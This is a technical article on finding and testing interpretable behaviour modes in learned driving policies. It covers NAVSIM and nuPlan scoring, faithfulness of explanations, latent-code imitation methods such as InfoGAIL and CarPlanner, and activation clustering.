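# Finding readable behaviour modes in learned driving policies and tracing them to what the car perceives

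## Driving policies, behaviour modes and the ways of testing an explanation

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns what a car senses, its own motion and a route command into a planned path or a control command. Suppose a car with such a policy keeps stopping at the same spot on a street, where a van is parked in the lane, a worn stop line crosses the road and there is a green traffic light further on. Any of these could be making the car stop, and nobody can tell which one by watching the car from outside.

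Older driving systems had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so testers could read what one module passed to the next. An end-to-end model is a driving policy trained as one network from sensor data to planned path, and it lacks those interfaces. Its planner, the part that chooses the path, is only the last few stages of the network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes debugging such models as rounds of data curation and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses".

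### How a policy arrives at a path

The simplest design directly regresses one sequence of future positions from camera images and the car's motion. It is usually trained to imitate recorded human driving, which causes problems where the road allows more than one sensible manoeuvre. If half the drivers in the training data went round a parked van and half waited behind it, a network that minimises its average distance from all of their paths can produce a path that no driver took. *AlpaSafe* (2026) gives this averaging as a reason for planners that keep several candidate paths. Direct regression also makes a stop harder to explain, because there is no rejected alternative to compare it with.

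Trajectory scoring keeps the alternatives. The planner holds a set of candidate paths, gives each one a score for the present scene and drives the best. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, write the choice as

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of candidates, $o_t$ the sensor input at time $t$, $s$ the learned scorer and $\tau^*$ the path that the car drives. The set can be a fixed vocabulary, which engineers make by clustering large numbers of recorded human paths, or a small batch of proposals that another network generates for the scene at hand. Size matters for the fixed kind. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of Hydra-MDP, a widely used scoring planner, from 1,024 paths to 16,384, its driving score rose from 85.0 to 87.4, and at 32,768 a 48-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory. Their own planner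 stores 1,024 path shapes and 256 speed profiles separately and combines them, which makes 262,144 candidates. That split also happens to suit the description of behaviour, since a needless stop is a fault in the speed profile alone.

GTRS, one of the two planners that Motzkus and Bernhard analysed, uses both stored and newly generated candidate paths. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, trained its scorer on 16,384 stored paths, dropping a random half in each batch. At driving time they gave it 8,192 stored paths plus 100 new ones from a diffusion model, which generates a path by refining noise. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each quality it scores, such as avoiding collisions, making progress or obeying traffic lights. An investigator can therefore check which head gave a low score to the path that would have carried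 on past the van. These scores need careful reading because, as Motzkus and Bernhard note, the rule-keeping heads predict the absence of a violation, so the traffic-light head gives the top score where there is no traffic light.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces both words and driving actions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes three VLAs, Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA, that entered a challenge run by the robotaxi company Waymo. All three take camera images and the car's recent motion, write out a chain of reasoning, and then write the car's future positions as text too. A VLA thus produces a written account of its driving as part of its normal output, but that account alone cannot show whether it helped produce the path.

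Real systems mix these designs. *AlpaSafe* freezes a driving VLA and trains a scorer on the VLA's internal representation of the scene. The VLA interprets the scene and the scorer determines what the car does, so an explanation based only on the VLA's text would leave out the scorer's role in the decision.

### Modes, cues, concepts and features

A behaviour mode is a recurring way of driving that a policy switches into, such as following a car or stopping for a light. This sense of "mode" differs from the one in planning papers, where a multi-modal planner considers several possible paths, and in papers on VLAs, where "multi-modal" means a mix of images and text. On the street with the van, the mode could be "stopping for a light" or "waiting behind a vehicle", since both stop the car in the same place.

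A cue is whatever in the scene or situation triggers a mode. The van, the stop line, the light and the car's own low speed as it approaches them are all possible cues. A concept is a property with a human name, such as "stationary vehicle within ten metres", that a unit of the network represents. Engineers may have trained the unit to represent it, or an analysis may have found that it does. The network may fail to represent a cue that is present, as when the van is there but the unit reads zero.

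A feature is a direction that an analysis isolates in latent space, the space of the network's internal activations. It may or may not have a clear human meaning. For example, a feature that rises behind parked vans, beside bus shelters and on wet afternoons may well contribute to the stop, even though nobody has a word for it.

A failure mode is a recurring kind of error. For example, a car has a failure mode if it generally mistakes parked vans for the tail of a queue and waits for them to move, whereas a single odd stop is only an incident. The error occurs within an otherwise appropriate behaviour mode, since waiting behind a stationary vehicle is right in a traffic jam. Motzkus and Bernhard found something similar in GTRS, where a feature that responds to a car close ahead influences the traffic-light score. They suspect that the network learned this from a coincidence in its training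 data, because a car close ahead often means a junction with lights.

A finished analysis should give an engineer five things for each mode: a name, a detector, the cues that trigger the mode, its effect on the path and its failure rate. The detector is a rule or a small classifier that takes the network's activations or outputs at a given moment and returns whether the mode is on. Without a detector, nobody can count how often the mode occurs. The effect on the path should be a quantity, such as metres of progress lost or the change in speed after two seconds. The failure rate needs a stated denominator. For a stopping mode, it could be needless stops as a share of all stops in the mode, or missed stops as a share of all occasions that called for a stop. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

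### Measuring the driving

Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's planned paths with recorded driving, while closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive, so each error changes what the car encounters next.

- nuPlan is a dataset and closed-loop simulator for planners, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.
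- NAVSIM, the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, scores four-second plans on real sensor frames from OpenScene, a 120-hour reissue of nuPlan data.
- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, with computer-made streets, buildings and vehicles, that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues presented in *CARLA* (2017).
- The Waymo end-to-end dataset, WOD-E2E, holds 4,021 twenty-second recordings of situations so rare that they make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

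The oldest open-loop measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and the recorded position over the $T$ steps of the plan:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

Average displacement error (ADE) penalises a safe path that differs from the human driver's, but not a dangerous one close to it. The *NAVSIM* paper describes a worse problem with nuScenes, an older dataset in which about 75% of the scenes are straight driving. A small network given only the car's own motion, and no images, achieved the best ADE on nuScenes at the time. This matters when searching for a policy's cues, because a policy can score well with its own speed as its only cue.

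Xu and colleagues found the same weakness using human ratings. In their Waymo challenge, raters score three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, and a plan scores best by staying close to a highly rated path. Across 19 entries, these ratings correlated only mildly with average displacement error (ADE). WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, at 2.8, but one of the poorer ratings, while HMVLM had a good rating despite a high error.

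NAVSIM replaces the distance with a short simulation. The policy receives one real frame and commits to a four-second plan. A controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan at ten steps a second, while every other road user replays its recorded motion. The terminology is loose here: *FlowR2A* (2026) calls this procedure closed-loop, whereas *S2Planner* (2026) insists, correctly, that nobody queries the planner a second time and that no other driver reacts to it. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

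$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

The second version of NAVSIM extends it to the EPDMS, with more rules and a different treatment of comfort.

| Sub-score | What it checks | In PDMS | In EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collisions | The car causes no collision (half marks for hitting a static object) | multiplier | multiplier |
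| DAC, drivable area compliance | The car stays on the drivable surface | multiplier | multiplier |
| DDC, driving direction compliance | The car keeps to the permitted direction | absent | multiplier |
| TLC, traffic light compliance | The car obeys the lights | absent | multiplier |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, relative to what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover | weight 5 | weight 5 |
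| TTC, time to collision | At constant speed and heading, the car would never be too close to a crash | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| C, comfort | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | weight 2 | split into HC and EC |
| HC, history comfort | Comfort, counting the motion just before the plan | absent | weight 2 |
| EC, extended comfort | Successive plans do not jolt against each other | absent | weight 2 |
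| LK, lane keeping | The car stays near the middle of its lane | absent | weight 2 |

These formulas penalise a needless stop only lightly. A car that stops smoothly behind the van hits nothing, stays on the road and keeps its distance, so it loses only its progress points and still scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100. In one stage of the EPDMS it would score 11/16, or 69. nuPlan's closed-loop score penalises the stop more heavily, because Karnchanachari and colleagues made "making progress" a multiplier that can reduce the whole score to zero. The progress column is therefore a better guide to phantom stops than the overall score.

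The evaluator computes PDMS for each scene and then takes the mean, and *S2Planner* warns against recalculating the total from averaged columns. For example, if the car collides in one scene and drives off the road in another, but gets full marks for everything else, both scenes score zero and so does their mean. Multiplying the column averages (0.5 for NC and 0.5 for DAC) would instead give 0.25.

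The choice of scenes affects the score as much as the scoring formula does. On unfiltered OpenScene data, a policy that holds a constant speed and heading scores 79% in *NAVSIM*, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The benchmark therefore excludes scenes that this baseline solves and those where the recorded human scores badly. On the remaining scenes, the baseline scores 22% and the humans score 95%.

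A single four-second plan still leaves out what happens after a mistake. Pseudo-simulation, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, developed for NAVSIM v2, adds a second stage. Before any planner arrives, the evaluators reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render camera views from positions around the place where the human driver was four seconds later, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. The planner is then scored on the real frame ($s_1$) and on each rendered view ($s_2^i$), and the final score is

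$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x^i$ is the starting position of view $i$, $\hat{x}$ is the endpoint of the planner's first plan, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a view's weight falls with distance from that endpoint, so the nearest views count most. A filter also ignores any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene, such as crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. Cao and colleagues concede that this can hide real failures, since human driving is not a perfect standard.

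They compared the method with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. A linear fit on the two-stage score explained 80% of the variance in those scores, against 70% for the one-stage version, and ADE was nearly useless as a predictor. The method needs 13 planner calls per scene, where full simulation needs 80. They do not claim that its scores correlate with driving on real roads. They also discourage people from quoting an EPDMS without the second stage, which matters when comparing results. The top score on the official leaderboard in March 2026 was 56.6, while Sun and colleagues report 90.1 for *SparseDriveV2*. A gap that wide almost certainly reflects two different protocols and is weak evidence of which planner drives better.

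Closed-loop scores, including the failure rate of a behaviour mode, also depend on how the surrounding traffic is simulated. In nuPlan, the surrounding cars either replay their recordings or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Replayed cars may hit the car being tested if it brakes where the original driver did not. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule with learned traffic. Rule-based planners then lost the advantage they had in rule-based traffic, and learned planners improved.

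### From a plausible story to a cause

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that actually produced the decision. The rest of this section depends on that distinction. They wrote about language software, but the distinction applies equally to cars. So does their rule that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could see whether it was faithful would not need the explanation.

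An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

Tests of an explanation range from weak to strict, and the weakest is whether the explanation sounds right. For example, anyone who can see the van will immediately accept "It stopped for the van."

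A stronger test is whether the explanation correlates with behaviour. For example, a feature may be highly active whenever the car stops behind something. This is evidence, but a network can represent something without using it. In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, a feature for the yellow markings found at left turns was strongly active while GTRS selected a path straight ahead. Activation measures how strongly a feature responds, while attribution estimates how much it contributed to a given output. This feature's estimated contribution to the selected path was negative, so a label based on activation alone would have wrongly suggested that a left-turn cue supported going straight.

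A stronger explanation predicts new behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways to test this. If the explanation is a model, such as a list of rules, its fidelity is the share of the network's decisions that it reproduces. Otherwise, people see the input and the explanation and guess what the network did. In driving, the new cases must come from separate recordings, because frames half a second apart are nearly identical. Even an explanation that predicts well can rely on the wrong cue. If every parked van in the data stands near a traffic light, "stops for vans" and "stops near lights" may predict equally well until someone tests them on a van with no light nearby.

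An explanation has the strongest support when changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour. A counterfactual edit changes one element of the input and keeps everything else fixed, for example by painting the van out of the camera image. The element can also be a physical object, such as a traffic cone in a road test. An intervention changes an internal feature instead. Ablation removes the feature, and steering raises or lowers it. Motzkus and Bernhard isolated features in GTRS with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When they set three of those features to zero, the EPDMS rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the untouched planner's 0.524, while ego progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The experiment shows that these features affected the driving, but it gives less evidence of what they mean, because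 Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their influence on several scoring heads.

A negative result on this rung is harder to interpret than a positive one. If the car still stops after the van is removed, the van may be irrelevant, or the stop line may have been enough on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg cite two measures that help to distinguish these cases. Comprehensiveness is how much the decision changes when the supposed causes are removed, and sufficiency is how far those causes alone reproduce the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the same problem in language models, adds that all such tests are proxies and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. For example, an explanation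 of why the car stopped for the van might hold only on dry streets in daylight.

How much of this testing a label still needs depends on its source. Some labels come from the model itself, as when a VLA writes that it is yielding to a cyclist. Such an explanation is only plausible at first. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) aims to improve on this by tying the path generator to the stated manoeuvre. Other labels come from an analyst, who sorts a trained policy's outputs or activations into clusters, rules or features and names them. These labels initially rest on correlation.

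The remaining labels are built in, because engineers trained the policy to choose among a few discrete modes or to pass its decision through named concepts. These labels are at least part of the computation that turns an image into a path, but they would still need testing by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. Researchers treated attention, the weights a network places on parts of its input, as interpretable by construction until later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights explained the network's decisions.

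## Training a policy with discrete modes built in

Engineers can build behaviour modes into a driving policy by giving it an extra input, a small discrete variable called a latent code. The policy computes its action from both the scene and the code, so it can drive differently in the same scene when the code changes. On the street with the parked van, one code might make the car wait and another might make it drive around the van. The mode is then a number that anyone can log. Training is the hard part, because ordinary imitation doesn't ensure that the code affects the driving, and even a code that does may not match any behaviour a driver would recognise.

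### The mutual-information term

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) presents an early method for learning such codes when the demonstrations mix several ways of driving and nobody has labelled which is which. The method extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the policy drives in a simulator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's pairs of state $s$ and action $a$ from human ones. The policy earns more reward the more closely its pairs resemble the human ones.

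Plain GAIL treats all the demonstrations as the work of one driver. Adding a code $c$ to the policy's input doesn't change that, since the network can match the data equally well with $c$ having no effect. Li, Song and Ermon therefore reward the mutual information between the code and the trajectory $\tau$ that the car drives:

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c\mid\tau)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $I$ is the amount by which watching the drive reduces uncertainty about the code. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each code given a trajectory, which nobody has. A third network, $Q$, estimates that probability instead, and this gives a lower bound:

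$$L_I(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c),\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,c)}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\tau)$$

The expectation is the average log-probability that $Q$ assigns to the code in use, and it approaches zero as the code becomes easier to infer from the driving. $H(c)$ is constant because engineers fix the code distribution $p(c)$ in advance, and it is the maximum value of the bound. The bound is tight when $Q$ matches the true probabilities. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the code has no effect on the driving, the best $Q$ can do is assign each code a probability of 0.5, so the expectation is −0.69 and the bound is zero. If the driving always reveals the code, the bound reaches 0.69.

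The imitation contest between the policy $\pi$ and the discriminator $D$ has the value

$$V(\pi,D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_E$ stands for the human expert and $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the policy. The discriminator raises $V$ by telling the two drivers apart, and the policy lowers it by driving more like the human. The full objective adds the bound to this contest:

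$$\min_{\pi,Q}\Big(\max_{D} V(\pi,D) - \lambda_1 L_I(\pi,Q) - \lambda_2 H(\pi)\Big)$$

The $\lambda_1$ term rewards codes that show in the driving, and the $\lambda_2$ term rewards variety in the policy's actions.

Each round of training draws a batch of codes and drives one simulated run per code, with the code fixed throughout the run. It then updates the discriminator, $Q$ and the policy in turn. In practice $Q$ takes single state-action pairs as input, because processing whole sequences of images would take too much computation.

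### What the codes captured in a racing simulator

Li, Song and Ermon ran the InfoGAIL driving experiments in TORCS, an open-source racing game. The policy received raw images plus ten numbers describing the car's velocity, any damage to the car and the policy's last two actions. In one task, a human driver overtook another car on the left or the right, and in the other, the driver took a bend on the inside or the outside lane. The researchers had 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each and gave the policy two codes.

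By the end of training, each code produced one of the two manoeuvres, with few exceptions. As a check against the human data, $Q$ was also run on frames from the demonstrations. For overtaking, it identified the right manoeuvre in 81.9% of frames, compared with 55.4% for k-means clustering and 61.7% for principal component analysis. Two classifiers trained on labels, a support vector machine and a convolutional network, reached 85.8% and 90.8%. For bends, $Q$ was right almost every time.

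Without the mutual-information term, GAIL merged the two ways of overtaking. Its car passed the other car on the right, then swung sharply left when it was already ahead. Li, Song and Ermon attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one state-action pair at a time and so does not penalise a drive if each moment looks human on its own.

The result is still narrow. They chose demonstrations with exactly two manoeuvres and supplied exactly two codes, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find the right number of modes in ordinary driving. Their best-known driving figure, an average distance of 1,227 before a crash compared with 1,204 for the human, comes from runs without a latent code, so it isn't evidence about modes.

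Igl, Shah and colleagues at Waymo and Oxford ran a harder test in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2023). They added the same kind of term to a stronger version of GAIL and trained it on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 487,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic. With discrete codes, the share of simulated segments with a collision fell from 5.39% to 4.82%, a change smaller than the baseline's variation between training runs. The policy matched human choices at junctions better on average, but matched the distance humans travelled slightly less well. Igl and colleagues point out that the term makes the code carry some information but doesn't make that information useful. For example, two codes that both stop the car behind the van, one half a metre further back than the other, would satisfy the bound perfectly.

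### Learning when to switch

A code that stays fixed for a whole run suits an overtake but not a drive across town. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) makes this objection to GAIL with latent codes in general. The usual alternative is an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Engineers normally write these rules by hand, but Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller*, had a network learn them from human driving.

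The input is a bird's-eye view of the street with roads and vehicles already coloured by type, so the network skips most of the work of perception. A convolutional network reduces this picture to a list of numbers $p_i$, the visual predicates, which are meant to register things like lanes and pedestrians. Each predicate has its own matrix $W_i$ of transitions between states, and the automaton updates as

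$$q_t = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i W_i\big)\Big)\, q_{t-1}$$

where $q_t$ holds the probability of each state at time $t$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and the softmax turns each column into probabilities. Since the softmax gives even a zero entry some probability, the automaton can never completely rule out a transition, and the car is always in a blend of states. Anyone who wants a single mode label has to take the most probable state or set a threshold.

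The blend then sets the strength and damping of a spring-like controller that pulls the car towards a target moving along the lane. The states therefore determine how strongly the car follows the target, which comes from outside the automaton.

In one roundabout, saliency maps (which show the image regions that most affect a state) first highlighted the edges of the road. When other cars cut in ahead, probability moved from state $q_2$ to $q_3$, and the map for $q_3$ highlighted those cars. Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues describe $q_2$ as avoiding the road edge and $q_3$ as avoiding vehicles. But $q_3$ had also highlighted the road edge before the cars appeared, so "avoiding vehicles" describes only part of what it does. They acknowledge that states may have no clear human meaning, and that the objects corresponding to a given predicate change during a drive. The names also still need to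 be tested with a counterfactual edit, such as removing the cars from the picture.

The way the automaton is trained also weakens the claim about transitions. Nobody knows the true state, so each training example starts from a uniform or random state, and the automaton learns from isolated steps instead of whole drives. Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues call this a preliminary solution.

They tested the full controller on 200 scenes from nuScenes, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded motion. It stayed much closer to the human path than the alternatives, with an average displacement of 5.87 against 14.25 for the next best. It came close to other vehicles in 16.2% of cases, against 19.0% for the human drivers and 11.0% for a plain convolutional network. When they separated the two parts, the similarity to human driving came mostly from the spring-like controller, while the automaton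 mainly reduced close encounters and harsh acceleration. Raising the number of states from 3 to 12 made the driving more human-like, but acceleration jumped at 12. They say fewer states are easier to explain, which is plausible, but none of their four metrics measures this.

### Defining the modes before training

Engineers can avoid having to name the codes afterwards by deciding what they mean first. Chen, Tonkens and Pavone (2023), in *Categorical Traffic Transformer*, do this for a model that predicts the movements of everyone in a scene. One part of their code gives the lane that each road user will occupy at the end of the prediction. The other part describes each pair of road users by how far the line between them turns, $\Delta\theta$:

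$$h = \begin{cases}\text{clockwise} & \Delta\theta < -\hat\theta\\ \text{static} & -\hat\theta \le \Delta\theta < \hat\theta\\ \text{counterclockwise} & \Delta\theta \ge \hat\theta\end{cases}$$

with $\hat\theta$ a fixed threshold. If a car is merging ahead, the line turns one way when our car yields and the other way when it goes first, so $h$ records the passing order. A program can calculate both parts from any recording, and nobody has to label anything by hand.

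These labels also address mode collapse, in which a model's supposedly different predictions all become the same one. Chen and colleagues trace it to a common training method that compares every prediction with the single path the driver took, which pushes all the predictions towards the most likely manoeuvre. Their model compares only the prediction for the true mode with the recording. The other modes have no recording to compare with, so a consistency loss penalises their predictions only if they don't follow their assigned mode. For example, if the recorded driver waited behind the van, the "change lane" prediction has to end in the other lane but is otherwise unconstrained.

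The model's most likely prediction had the correct lanes and passing orders in 76.2% of cases on nuScenes and 70.3% on the Waymo data, compared with 60.0% and 35.5% for the benchmark model. For anyone who wants to use the code as a label, it matters more how often the predicted path followed the passing order it was given. It did so 92.9% of the time on nuScenes and 86.0% on the Waymo data, so up to one label in seven did not match the path. Following a code could also produce absurd predictions, such as a parked car suddenly merging into a lane.

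Only some of this carries over to a policy that drives one car. With $N$ road users and $M$ lanes there are $M^N \times 3^{N(N-1)/2}$ combinations. For five road users and four lanes that is about 60 million, so Chen and colleagues have to sample the likely ones. A planner needs only its own lane and its order relative to the other four road users, which gives 324 combinations. The automatic labels and the consistency loss transfer directly, but the accuracy figures don't, because they measure how well a model predicts what other drivers will do, whereas a planner's code has to determine what its own car does.

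*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a planner of this kind. Each mode pairs one of up to five map routes with one of twelve speed ranges, for at most 60 modes. During training, the correct mode is the route nearest the recorded path's endpoint, paired with the speed range that the path falls in. The planner generates a path for every mode and picks one. Its results suggest that a planner with readable modes can still be competitive. On 261 nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic, it scored 94.07, ahead of the best imitation planner at 91.92 and the rule-based PDM-Closed at 90.05. In traffic that reacts to the car, PDM-Closed was slightly better, at 91.64 against 91.1.

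The final choice of path combines the network's score for each mode with hand-written scores for safety, progress and comfort, so the car may not drive the mode that the network ranked first. An engineer should therefore log the mode of the path that the car drives. The modes also describe only the car's route and speed, not the reason for them, so waiting behind the van and stopping for the light would both be "this lane, very slow".

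### How many codes, and how long to hold them

With too few codes, different manoeuvres have to share one. A team can check for this by clustering the paths under each code to see whether they form separate groups, using the same methods as for networks without built-in modes. With too many codes, people can no longer learn what each one means. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026), which revives the mutual-information reward for generative policies in general, uses 4, 8 or 16 codes and reports that discrete codes were easier to learn and more stable than continuous ones.

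Several recent driving models have discrete codes that are not modes in this sense. *NativeDrive* (2026) describes each second of motion with four tokens from a codebook of 2,048 entries, and the planner in *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) has about 67 million possible code combinations. These codes are designed to reconstruct paths accurately, so a log of them would be no easier to interpret than the path itself.

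How long a code stays fixed also matters. If a policy drew a new random code at every time step, it might start to pull round the van, switch to waiting, and end up straddling the lane line. Zhang and colleagues identify this inconsistency in planners that sample each step of a path separately, so they keep the mode constant along the whole path. Their planner still makes a new plan ten times a second in simulation, so the mode can change between plans. This is a reasonable compromise for most driving, but anyone counting modes has to decide how brief a change to ignore.

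If training infers the code from the recorded future, holding a code for longer can also let it carry information that the policy should get from the scene. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light. An encoder given the next nine seconds of the recording can put "sets off after four seconds" into the code, and the policy can then reproduce the recording without using the light. On the road, the future is unavailable, so the system draws a code at random, and the car may set off on red. Igl and colleagues built such a policy and found collisions in 35.1% of segments, against 1.2% in the recordings. But the best of its 16 attempts per scene was on average only 1.12 metres from the human path, the joint best result in the comparison, so this displacement measure did not expose the fault.

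To fix this, they use inferred codes for part of each training batch and random codes for the rest, and only the discriminator scores the drives generated with random codes. Collisions fell to 4.2% with no loss of displacement accuracy. InfoGAIL avoids the problem because it draws its codes at random throughout training. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), which simulates the vehicles around a self-driving car, avoids it by assigning each vehicle to one of three style clusters based on its recent motion, which can't show when a light will change. It then assigns the vehicle to one of three expert networks within the cluster.

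### Codes for driving style

Much of the newest work concerns driving style (how cautiously or briskly a car drives) more than manoeuvres. The policy in *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes reward weights as input, and its "conservative", "moderate" and "aggressive" styles are three chosen points on a continuous scale. *STAGE* (2026) found that a code learned from demonstrations mixed style with unrelated patterns, so it uses human preferences to supervise a separate style value.

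*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Each simulated vehicle has four continuous numbers, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. Their meaning is fixed in advance because each is the vehicle's score on a formula, standardised across the dataset, with random noise added. The scores count penalties, so a high "speed" number means slow driving. On Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic, the model scored 0.7145 for realism, below the leading model's 0.7855.

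To test the controls, Lu and colleagues raised one number at a time, kept the random seed the same and compared the result with an unsteered run. This directly tests whether a code affects the policy's behaviour, and it works equally well for discrete codes. One version of their model gave a safety label only to vehicles already close to a hazard, so most vehicles had none, and the safety control's effect was indistinguishable from zero (0.21 ± 0.22). When every vehicle had a label that faded with distance from the hazard, the effect was 0.66 ± 0.10.

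The other controls show why an effect alone isn't enough. In an early version, the speed control looked six times as strong as in the final model, but 76% of the steered vehicles had stalled. The final version kept 95% of recorded speed. For acceleration, Lu and colleagues describe the unsteered baseline as near zero, yet they report it as +4.77 in their results, above the +4.19 that the code achieved without extra guidance, so the code's own contribution is unclear. The road-keeping control raised its own score by 0.61, but a physical measure of driving off the road changed by −0.12 and distance from the lane centre changed by about zero, so the control improved its score without keeping vehicles on the road.

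## Recovering modes from a trained policy with clusters and decision rules

Most driving policies have no mode variable to log, but an analyst can look for modes in the trained network's activations. If the network distinguishes "waiting behind a vehicle" from "stopping for a light", its activations should differ between the two, even when the car stops in the same place. One approach is to record the activations over many episodes, group similar ones and inspect each group to see what the car was doing. Another is to fit a rule that predicts a single neuron's activity from the state of the car.

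### Clustering the activations

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) applies the first approach to Mountain Car, a textbook control task unrelated to road driving. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and from many starting points it must first back up the left-hand hill to gain energy. The state consists of position and velocity, and the only action is to accelerate left or right.

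They proceeded in four steps:

1. They started the trained policy from 100 combinations of position and velocity, spread evenly over the possible range, and let it drive to the goal each time. At every time step they saved the outputs of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer.
2. They reduced the 64 numbers to 13, because distances become less informative in high dimensions and many of the units were constant or nearly duplicated others. Thirteen was the number of principal components needed to explain 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they set by trial and error.
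3. They grouped stretches of each run, instead of single moments, with a trajectory-clustering algorithm called TRACLUS.
4. They plotted the groups against position and velocity, and gave some of them names.

For the second step they used PaCMAP, which places the points in the smaller space so as to minimise

$$w_{NB}\sum_{\text{near}}\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10+\tilde d_{ij}}+w_{MN}\sum_{\text{mid-near}}\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10000+\tilde d_{ij}}+w_{FP}\sum_{\text{far}}\frac{1}{1+\tilde d_{ij}}$$

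where $\tilde d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the smaller space and the $w$ terms are weights that change during the fit. The first two sums pull together pairs that were close or fairly close in the original 64 dimensions, and the third pushes other pairs apart.

TRACLUS then cuts each run into line segments wherever its direction changes sharply. Two segments are neighbours if their distance, which combines their offset and the angle between them, is below a threshold $\epsilon$. A segment with enough neighbours forms the core of a cluster, its neighbours join it, and the remaining segments count as noise. Remman and Lekkas chose the $\epsilon$ that made the neighbour counts as uneven as possible, since an $\epsilon$ that is far too small or far too large gives every segment about the same number of neighbours.

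The clustering algorithm labelled many of the segments as noise, and each of these was then assigned to its nearest cluster. This makes the plot tidier, but it gives a mode to moments that the algorithm had left without one. In a driving log, it would be safer to keep "no mode" as a separate label.

Clustering the 64 raw activations gave 17 groups, at least one of which mixed three different behaviours. Clustering after a PaCMAP projection gave 42 groups, most of them cleaner. Both runs used the same network and episodes, so the number of modes depends heavily on the projection. Remman and Lekkas also chose the PaCMAP setting by eye, based on which one separated the data most clearly. One of the 42 groups still appeared to mix behaviours, which they attributed to poor driving in that region rather than poor clustering. They may be right, but anyone who explains mixed groups this way can no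 longer use them to detect bad clustering.

The groups helped Remman and Lekkas find two faults in the policy. In one run, the car began in a group they had named accelerating towards the goal, but then reversed. When they forced a single step to the left at the start, the total reward rose from 17 to 22, which means the car arrived five steps sooner. In another run, three forced steps to the right raised the reward from 37 to 41. These edits show that the policy drove badly from two starting states. They don't show that the network uses anything corresponding to the groups, because they changed only the car's actions and not the network's activations. Remman and Lekkas accept that someone who knew the task could have found both faults by watching the car.

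In road driving, unlike in Mountain Car, activations may cluster by street whatever the car is doing, because camera images from one street look alike. If every recording of a parked van comes from the same street, a group named "waits behind a van" may only reflect how that street looks. An analyst should check which routes each group appears on and distrust any group that appears on only one. It also helps to repeat the clustering on an untrained copy of the network, because groups that appear there too reflect similarity between the inputs rather than training.

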